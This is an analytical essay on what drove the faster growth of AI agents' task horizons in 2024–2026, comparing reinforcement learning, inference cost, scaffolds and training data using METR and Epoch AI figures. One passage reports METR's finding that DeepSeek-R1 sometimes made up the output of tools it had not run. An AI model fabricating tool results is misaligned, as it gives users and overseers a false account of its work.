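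OpenAI's spending doesn't suggest that its compute grew 6.9-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's budget for research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.8. For compute to grow 6.9-fold, each dollar would have had to buy 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, far more than chips improve in a year. The 2025 models partly reflect earlier spending, because there is some delay between buying compute and releasing a model, but that can't explain the whole difference unless compute had grown much faster before 2024 than the same data show.

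Shifting compute towards experiments could speed up algorithmic progress without extra spending, but there is little left to shift. Epoch AI found that experiments already took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. That share cannot double, so at the rates in Whitfill and colleagues' data, the shift could give the horizon a one-time gain of less than one doubling.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms are equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.5 each year. Including that gain, effective compute (A × C) doubled about 21 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while the horizon doubled 7 times. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, effective compute doubled about 6 times, which at the same ratio would raise the horizon from 5 minutes to roughly 22, or to 32 with the highest estimate of GPT-5's compute. METR measured 137 minutes on TH1.

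Reasoning training could explain some of this gap if it was an unusually large improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that it achieves the same performance with about a tenth as much pretraining. In the calculation above, a factor of ten raises the prediction for GPT-5 from 22 minutes to about 48. The remaining factor of nearly three would have to come from the growth of reinforcement learning after the first reasoning models, from training aimed at agents, or from causes outside training. Epoch AI's estimate varies between benchmarks, and no one has made one for METR's tasks.

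In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, a single discovery raises A once, after which growth returns to the pace that compute allows. A series of tenfold increases in reinforcement learning would look like faster growth while it lasted. The theory is therefore consistent with a temporary speedup, but its claim that compute growth sets the pace at every moment does not fit the growth in 2024 and 2025.

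### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Two models that share a base model offer a much cleaner test than a trend does. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is V3's base model with reasoning training added, so the pretraining is identical. Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was about 18% higher than V3's. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, while leading companies often spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model.

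On the ECI, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Even at the faster rate of progress of reasoning models, a gain of 6.6 points would take nearly six months. Because this gain involved almost no extra pretraining, it is among the best evidence that reinforcement learning can raise general scores quickly.

R1's task horizon, however, was only slightly longer than V3's. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had placed V3 level with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three weeks later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gave R1 a horizon of slightly over 35 minutes and V3 one of slightly under 33, on an earlier set of tasks. METR called the small difference striking. On a separate set of machine learning research tasks, R1 did only marginally better than V3.

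METR measured V3 and R1 again in June 2025 on TH1 and found time horizons of 18 minutes for V3 (interval 9 to 35) and 27 minutes for R1 (14 to 51). That is a 1.46-fold increase, or about four months of growth at the old rate, but the intervals overlap heavily. Updated versions of V3 and R1 reached 23 and 31 minutes, but at 80% success the updated V3 had the longer horizon, at 5.3 minutes compared with 3.8 for the updated R1.

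OpenAI's models show a much bigger effect. Epoch AI judges that GPT-4o was probably o1's predecessor, and o1 did not use much more training compute than GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the ECI rose 7 points, about as much as from V3 to R1, and the task horizon grew 2.4-fold.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | TH1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 | 9 min |
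| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 29 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 18 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 27 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 141.8 | 54 min |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | about 30 min |

METR suspected that R1 had not been post-trained to work as an agent. R1 sometimes invented the output of tools it had not run, ignored the instruction to make exactly one tool call, and rarely recovered from its mistakes. Its benchmark results are consistent with this. R1 scored 30 and 38 percentage points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, which test self-contained programming problems, but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes faults in real code repositories, and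 3 points higher on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing.

Reasoning training alone therefore seems to lengthen horizons only modestly. Larger gains probably require agentic reinforcement learning, whose tasks resemble METR's. If Anthropic trained the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet for such tasks, that would also explain why it had a slightly longer horizon than R1 despite scoring 5 points lower on the ECI.

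The measured gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 may be smaller than the true gap. METR spent less than a week adapting its agent software to R1, and about one workday per model for the June measurements. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, and METR expected further adjustments to raise its results. The measured gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview may instead be too large, because METR ran the two models in different agent software and GPT-4o is only inferred to be the predecessor.

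### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing the effect of more pretraining without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for o1. In February 2025, OpenAI described it as its largest model yet and the next step in scaling pretraining. Its post-training resembled GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, against 142.7 for o1, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. The 90% intervals don't overlap. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and that it did worse than o1 on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

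METR estimated GPT-4.5's horizon at around 30 minutes. o1 had reached 39 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, reached 54 minutes. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model. If larger pretraining runs had been driving up the record horizon, GPT-4.5, as OpenAI's largest model, should have come close to setting a new record.

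GPT-4.5 was still a large improvement on its non-reasoning predecessors. It scored almost 9 points more than GPT-4o on the ECI, and its horizon was about three times as long. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that this is the improvement to expect from greater scale. The essay uses eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. It then extrapolates from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. According to the essay, pretraining still worked, but companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

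Both accounts can be right, since pretraining could continue to lengthen task horizons at its old rate while something else supplied the additional growth. METR's figures are roughly consistent with this. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the horizon doubled about every 290 days, which is slower than the old trend and far slower than the growth measured after 2024. The 30-minute estimate for GPT-4.5 is rough, because METR ran quick experiments on an early version of the model, using agent software that it had tuned for o1.

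No one can separate the effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining scale exactly, because one of the four models needed for the comparison is missing. GPT-4o has the smaller base without reasoning training, o1 probably has a similar base with it, and GPT-4.5 has the larger base without it. The missing model is GPT-4.5 with the same reasoning training as o1. If the two gains added up on the ECI, it would have scored about 151, which no released model reached until November 2025. It would have scored higher still if a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive, as one would expect since the training needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments to give a model of that size reasoning training.

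### Whether ordinary models sped up as well

Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster, and reasoning training can't have directly caused that. Their ECI scores were nearly flat in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points the next year. Epoch AI's trend line for these models averages the two years into a rise of 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models, so the difference between the two lines doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

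Reinforcement learning could have indirectly caused some of the progress in non-reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the outputs of reasoning models, based on how well it did on a mathematics competition. Other companies may have done the same. But the best non-reasoning score was already rising at 11.4 points a year between February and June 2024, from Claude 3 Opus to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From then to GPT-4.5, it rose at 11.1 points a year. Growth was as fast before o1-preview came out as after it, so reasoning models could have caused the early gains only if companies were already using them privately.

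The apparent stall in 2023 may be partly due to measurement error. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June version a score of 121.9. The best non-reasoning score rose by about 6 points a year from the March version to GPT-4.5, or by about 9 if measured from the June version. How much faster the reasoning models improved, at 14 points a year, depends a good deal on which GPT-4 score is more accurate.

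Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including some that answer without long reasoning, so its slower trend line for non-reasoning models ends early. One model that answers without long reasoning, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6 in July 2025. Extending the non-reasoning record to Kimi K2 gives growth of about 10 points a year since Claude 3 Opus. But by then the distinction between the two kinds of model meant less, because developers could apply reinforcement learning to checkable tasks in either.

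Comparing versions of the same model with and without long reasoning avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek's reasoning version scored 6.6 points higher in January 2025. Alibaba released both versions of Qwen3-235B that July, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. Moonshot's reasoning version of Kimi K2, released four months after the original, scored 5.5 points higher. If reasoning training had been adding more and more to a given base model, the gap should have widened over the year, but it did not in these three cases. That looks more like a one-time jump than faster growth. However, none of the three companies was at the frontier. At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, a far wider gap, though it is comparable only if the two models have the same base.

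## Inference spending, agent software and training data as other causes

Other changes came in the same months as reinforcement learning, so release dates alone can't separate its effects from theirs. Models used many more tokens per task (tokens are words or parts of words, and companies charge for output by the token), new agent software came into use, and AI developers concentrated on programming.

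Only some of these changes compete with reinforcement learning as explanations, because a competing cause would have lengthened horizons without it. Suppose that reinforcement learning teaches a model to keep working usefully for ten times as long, and that the extra work lengthens its horizon. The training then lengthens the horizon through the extra work, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two deserves the credit.

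| Change | A rival cause if | A route for reinforcement learning if |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens per task | Earlier models could have used the extra tokens equally well | Training is what makes long chains of thought useful |
| Better agent software | It improves results with the same model weights | Training with tools lets a model succeed in simple software |
| More code in training data | The code comes from pretraining or from worked examples | The examples come from models trained with reinforcement learning |
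| Choice of models to measure | METR's coverage of the frontier changed | – |

### Ord's split between training and longer output

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the gain from reasoning training depends on longer output. He used data from Epoch AI to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built the first from the second.

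Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with different amounts of reasoning. When Ord plotted its scores against the logarithm of output length, they lay close to a straight line. The older model's score fell slightly below this line. Ord attributed that gap, measured at equal output length, to training, and the rise along the line to longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
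|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier suggested that training and reasoning each accounted for about half of the gain. To isolate the effect of training, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned off, but even then it produced about twice as much text as its predecessor. Ord's method corrects for this, so it better measures the gain at a fixed output length.

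The shares still depend on the order of the calculation. Let R be the score of the reasoning model and B the score of the older one, at a short output length s or a long one l. Ord splits the total gain as follows:

R(l) − B(s) = [R(s) − B(s)] + [R(l) − R(s)]

It can equally well be split this way:

R(l) − B(s) = [B(l) − B(s)] + [R(l) − B(l)]

The first bracket is now what the older model would gain from writing more. On MATH level 5, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's. If the older model had gained nothing from that extra length, all 34 points would count as the effect of training. Ord has no measurement of B(l), and agrees that models learn to use such long chains productively through reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that training acts mainly through longer output, at least on questions like these, but not that horizons would have grown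 as fast without the training.

Ord estimated in a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI replied that such estimates rest on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A reader objected that training raises the level at which extra inference compute stops helping, so GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however much anyone spent on running it.

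### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Ord's second argument, from December 2025, uses METR's own tasks. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that a horizon could double every few months partly because each new agent spends more. METR's headline figures can't rule this out, because METR lets agents spend until their results stop improving, and often well beyond that point.

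METR had published a chart of horizon against spending with its GPT-5 results. It drew the chart from completed runs, and at each level of spending it counted any run that had cost more than that as a failure. Ord divided the spending needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon, which gives a price per hour of human work, regardless of how long the agent takes.

On this chart, each agent's hourly cost is lowest at a particular horizon, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, cost rises faster than the horizon. Ord marked a saturation point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. The last column below multiplies Ord's hourly costs by task length.

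| Worker | Point on the chart | Cost per human hour | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Any length | $120 | $240 for 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

By these figures, GPT-5 needed about 24 times the spending to make its horizon 2.7 times as long, and o3 at its full horizon cost nearly three times as much as a person. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in spending.

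The o3 figure is one of the least reliable in the table. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's later reasoning models from o1's prices, and Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, and the chart included only a few models. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later described the METR result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

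### Longer tasks and higher hourly costs

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) separates two reasons that total spending per task can rise: agents do longer tasks, or they spend more on tasks of the same length. Suppose that one agent spends $2 on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $16 on an eight-hour task. Spending has risen eightfold, as would a person's wages, so both agents cost $2 per hour of human work. If the successor instead spends $16 on the same one-hour task, its cost relative to a person has risen eightfold. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for the second case, because such increases must stop being worthwhile once the agent costs as much as a person.

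Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the post are made-up illustrations, so they are not evidence for this view.

Ord replied that in METR's real curves, some horizons grow as roughly the fifth power of cost at low spending, much faster than in Greenblatt's sketch. The curves for OpenAI's later reasoning models also cross, with o1 doing better than o3 or GPT-5 on small token budgets. If more reinforcement learning made a model better at every budget, o3 should have beaten o1 on small budgets too.

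Greenblatt objected that METR's curves show what happens when someone stops an agent early, not the best it could do on a small budget. An agent with millions of tokens available may leave essential work until late, and would work differently if it had to finish sooner. This objection, which Ord accepted, weakens the evidence from both the crossing curves and the sweet-spot prices, since both come from runs in which agents had no reason to limit their token use.

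A later analysis of METR's public data uses the cost of individual runs instead of these curves. The analyst multiplied each run's token count by an average of the model's input and output prices, then divided by what a person would be paid for the same task. For tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median successful run by current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person. This ratio did not rise from one frontier model to the next.

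The same analyst then calculated how horizons would have grown under a spending cap. One logistic curve gives the chance that a model passes a task of a given length, and a second gives the chance that a passing run costs less than the cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the model passes for less than the cap, and the capped horizon is the longest task for which that chance is at least 50%. The doubling time after 2024 was between 3.0 and 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost.

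This is strong evidence against the idea that horizons grew quickly only because agents came to cost more relative to people. The exact doubling times are less certain because some models drop out under the tightest caps, METR used different agent software for different models, and the analyst had to assume that tokens were split about equally between input and output.

### One 90-minute task, priced both ways

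Comparing GPT-5 with a person on a task that takes the person 90 minutes shows why the two methods disagree. At $120 an hour, the person costs $180. In the later analysis, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. For a 90-minute task, that is $0.86 per hour of human work, or 0.7% of the person's pay.

Ord's method calculates the hourly cost from the spending limit at which GPT-5's horizon reaches 90 minutes. In the same data, this limit is at least $10, so the hourly cost is at least $6.67. The limit is this high because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so GPT-5 must also pass some much longer tasks, which are expensive to run, before its 50% point reaches 90 minutes. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a four-hour task by the length of a 90-minute one.

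Ord's published figure for GPT-5 is much higher still, at $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The prices based on o1 probably account for much of the remaining difference. The analyst found that Ord's method overstated the median cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create or hide a trend.

But $1.29 understates the cost of getting the work done because it leaves out failures. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails once on average for each success. If the failed attempt uses up a $10 limit, the success costs about $11.29, or 6% of the person's pay. This also assumes that identifying failed attempts costs little. METR's scoring programs can identify them cheaply, but in ordinary work a person may have to check.

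Ord's argument is strongest for the first reasoning models. When the analyst included failures, the cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which were expensive to run even on tasks they did not complete. At the 80% horizon, o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive than other models. Some of the gain from the switch to reasoning may therefore have come with higher spending per human hour of work. That would be a one-time jump in cost, and the ratios for later models show no sign of a continued rise.

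The capped result also limits spending in dollars, so models can use more computation under the same cap if tokens become cheaper. The limit also grows with the length of the task. At the tightest cap, it is $3.75 for a task that takes a person one hour and $30 for one that takes eight. Ord could therefore be right that recent models need far more inference compute to reach their horizons, even though their cost relative to people has not risen. Reinforcement learning would then be the likely reason that models can make use of so much computation.

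### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can partly test the role of long chains of thought by making models answer without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on tasks from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects.

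The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper takes to answer it. They had measured times for some questions and used Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for many others. They calculated 50% horizons by METR's method. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

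A second measure of difficulty gave a similar result. The researchers had the reasoning model o3-mini attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, the models' horizons doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571 days). GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens.

Ward and colleagues give a doubling time of 182 days for METR's tasks, so horizons without written reasoning grew about half as fast. If the two sets of tasks were equivalent, roughly half the doublings since 2019 would depend on written reasoning. The interval allows for anything from none of the doublings, at 167 days, to almost three quarters, at 691 days.

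The researchers say the two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works largely through longer chains of thought. But their main estimate is a single slope from 2019 to 2026, so it doesn't show whether horizons without written reasoning also began to grow faster in 2024.

The slower trend does not isolate the contribution of pretraining. GPT-5.5 and the other recent models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights and may improve answers given without any written working. If it does, the doubling time from pretraining alone would be longer than 373 days. The estimate may also err in the other direction, because an instruction to answer at once is unusual for a reasoning model and may make it do worse than it could.

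Models also wrote out their reasoning before reasoning models existed. METR's agent software lets models reason in writing before each action, even if they have no reasoning training, so removing written reasoning takes away more than reinforcement learning added. The tasks also differ, since most of the 43 benchmarks consist of questions, while METR's tasks require an agent to run programs and respond to the results. A cleaner control would run base models and the reasoning models trained from them on METR's tasks in the same software. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 was close to this.

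### Agent software and token budgets

METR measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent, so better scaffolds could lengthen horizons even if models did not improve. The timing makes this reasonable to suspect, because METR originally developed Triframe, one of its two main scaffolds, for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR's other main scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

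In February 2026, METR (2026) compared these scaffolds with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also found no major improvement from commercial scaffolds.

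These tests don't show how much GPT-4 would have gained from Triframe. Better software could explain the speed-up only if it had tripled the later models' horizons relative to GPT-4's. That is hard to believe for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR measured it in the simpler ReAct loop. Software may have contributed more to the horizons of the first reasoning models. METR picks the scaffold after trying a model on a small set of tasks. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

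The oldest models required a different method. Rein said on AXRP that GPT-2 fails completely in an agent loop, and that one can instead compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The change of method makes the earliest part of the trend less comparable with the rest, but it can't explain a change between 2023 and 2025.

Larger token budgets are a weak explanation for similar reasons. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. When it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 32 million in Claude Code, the preliminary estimate of its horizon barely changed. For long tasks, Rein estimated that 8 million tokens cost at most a tenth as much as a person with the right expertise.

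If a model's horizon stops rising as its token budget grows, the budget limit was not holding the model back. But the model might still have done worse on the budget that was enough for GPT-4, because newer models might benefit from more tokens before their results level off.

In a July review of capability measures, METR (2026) cites two relevant studies from that year. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, and doing so more reliably, with little gain in efficiency. Folkerts and colleagues tested multi-step cyberattacks and found that both reach and efficiency improved. Neither result is evidence that an older model would catch up given the newer model's budget.

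An evaluator can also give every model the same token limit. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without it the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. A fixed limit rules out growing budgets as the cause of a trend, although models may still differ in how much of the limit they use.

### Code in the training data

Companies could have lengthened the horizons METR measured by pretraining on more code, or by fine-tuning on worked examples of software tasks, without extending reinforcement learning. This may be the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because companies disclose so little about their training data. It would also explain why the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had such a long horizon for its ECI score.

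METR's task suite would be sensitive to such a change because it covers the subjects developers focus on. Rein acknowledged that this can overstate models' abilities in other areas. If developers focused more on these subjects in 2024, horizons would have grown faster even if general progress had not sped up.

METR's task results may show an effect of training for software engineering. Filan noted on AXRP that models from GPT-4 onwards tend to pass and fail the same tasks, much more than earlier models do, and wondered whether every company had started training for software engineering. Rein did not know, and thought differences in agent software might be responsible. The pattern also starts with GPT-4, a year before horizons began to grow quickly.

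Training on a narrow range of tasks can greatly raise a model's measured horizon if the test suite has few tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but had a horizon of only 59 minutes because it passed none between two and four hours. If its training data had covered a few of those longer tasks, its horizon would have been well over an hour.

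More code in pretraining would be a separate cause from reinforcement learning, but other changes to the training data are harder to classify. For example, a company can have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and fine-tune the next model on them. The next model then benefits from reinforcement learning even if it isn't trained with it directly. The tasks that companies write for reinforcement learning are also training data, so a better supply of tasks and more reinforcement learning are partly the same cause.

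Training data explains the timing of individual gains less well. More code in pretraining should help models whether or not they reason at length, yet o1 had a much longer horizon than GPT-4o, its probable predecessor. A change in pretraining data could explain that gap only if OpenAI had replaced the base model, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show no sign of a large new pretraining run. Worked examples added after pretraining could still explain it.

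### Which models METR measures

METR's trend uses only the best model at each date, and the best one tends to appear better when METR measures more models. The usual 95% interval for a horizon estimate is about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The error for a single model is zero on average, but if METR measures five equally good models with independent errors, the highest estimate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high, or about 0.6 doublings.

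Moving from one serious candidate to five could therefore account for more than a third of the 1.6 doublings by which growth since GPT-4 exceeded the old trend. The real effect is probably much smaller, because all the models face the same tasks and most of their errors are correlated. The effect also happens only once, so horizons would keep growing faster only if METR kept increasing the number of closely matched models it measured.

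Gaps in METR's coverage matter most at the start of the period, because a model missing from 2023 could leave the early record too low and make later growth look too fast, while one missing from 2026 can only make growth look slower. However, the ECI covers many more models and shows the same slow year after GPT-4, so a model that METR didn't measure is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

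## Predictions of the reinforcement-learning explanation, checked on other tasks and on 2026 models

Researchers proposed most of these causes to explain growth they had already seen, so fitting the growth in 2024 and 2025 isn't strong evidence for any of them. The reinforcement learning explanation also makes two predictions about evidence that mostly arrived later, and either could have proved wrong.

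If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the speed-up, growth should have accelerated most on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as programming, mathematics and computer security, and least on tasks where people must judge the result or wait months for it.

The speed-up should also fade, because companies could multiply their reinforcement learning compute by ten every few months only while it was a small part of the total cost. Once it makes up a large share, its growth should slow.

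### Growth on other tasks with automatic checks

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks covering areas such as competition mathematics, science questions, competitive programming, operating a computer by sight and self-driving. Many benchmarks have no published results for individual tasks, so METR inferred the horizon from each model's overall score and how long the tasks take people. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months.

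The median is close to what METR found on its own suite for models since 2024, so fast growth is not limited to that suite. Self-driving improved most slowly, but this is weak support for the prediction because driving systems are a different kind of AI, trained by different methods. Nearly all the other benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the study includes very few tasks on which the reinforcement learning explanation predicts slow growth.

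A proper test would compare four growth rates:

effect = (after − before, on checkable tasks) − (after − before, on other tasks)

The "before" and "after" rates are how many times task horizons doubled per year before and after reasoning models arrived. METR's study mostly gives the "after" rate for checkable tasks. Nobody has measured either rate for other tasks, partly because those tasks are hard to score consistently over several years.

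Under the formula, a short horizon in a subject is not evidence of slow growth there. METR's horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind software. METR describes the trends in other subjects as similar exponential growth from different starting levels.

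Computer security also has clear checks, since an attack either gets into the target or doesn't. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Early in 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at under five months. This resembles METR's revision from seven months to about four. The confirmation is limited because the institute tested many of the same models as METR, and its newer estimate includes little data from before reasoning models.

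Progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index also sped up, which is some evidence for reinforcement learning over a rival explanation, that companies pretrained on more code. Extra code should have made software horizons grow faster but had much less effect on competition mathematics, while reinforcement learning suits mathematics because the answers are easy to check. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, even though a computer can also score its programming tasks. This suggests that automatic scoring is not enough, and that developers probably have to train on tasks fairly similar to those in the test.

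That makes the prediction narrower and harder to disprove. If a checkable benchmark shows no speed-up, a defender of the explanation can always reply that companies did not train for it.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

In November 2026, METR expanded its evaluations to include some tasks without clear, fast feedback, and published the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, described by Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

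We would expect this if reinforcement learning had driven progress, since nobody can write a quick program that recognises a good evaluation. But these results measure the level of ability, and other explanations also predict a low level. Designing research may be harder than programming, or there may be fewer good written examples of it. A model trained only by predicting text could have the same weakness.

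The explanation predicts that the gap widened once companies began this training, but the little evidence on change over time points weakly against that. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar", though a design could presumably clear that bar and still not be one METR would use. Judgement therefore improved during 2026, but we can't tell whether it improved more slowly than programming, because two grades on a verbal scale can't be converted into doublings.

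Testing old models on the new tasks would not help much either, because if every model from 2023 and 2024 fails completely, the results give no growth rate for the earlier period. METR also has only a few judgement tasks, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

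OpenAI's researchers now delegate a large amount of work to agents, so the explanation can be checked on tasks that no benchmark designer chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete these tasks without human help. The top two rows of the table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The bottom two are a rough conversion into horizons, which uses the geometric mean of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates.

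| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is one doubling every five months. If the curve had the same steepness in both months, the doubling time would be three and a half months. Both estimates are shorter than the old trend's doubling time of seven months, but the difference between them indicates how little we can establish from two success rates per month.

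The investor and author Ramez Naam draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. METR has not published horizons for many recent models, so the estimates are converted from the models' ECI scores. They are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google.

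Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That would be evidence about the growth rate, which matters more here. However, the table suggests how an 80% horizon can barely grow while agents improve a lot. Success rose more, in log-odds, on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the fitted curve became flatter. This held down the 80% horizon, as it can in METR's own data. The 16-minute figure is also an extrapolation, because these data begin at two hours.

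Some of Naam's larger ratios seem overstated. Naam estimates that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. In November, METR estimated the 50% horizon of recent models at roughly a working week, or 40 hours. On TH1 the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. The ratio of 33, which compares like with like, holds up much better under this check.

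Even if the 33-fold gap is real, it is mostly a difference in level, and part of it may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code, so if OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers, they would be much shorter for the same work. Multiplying OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes by those factors gives 11 to 40 hours. This difference could explain much of the gap, but METR compared the two groups on only a few tasks, so it can't show that the gap isn't real.

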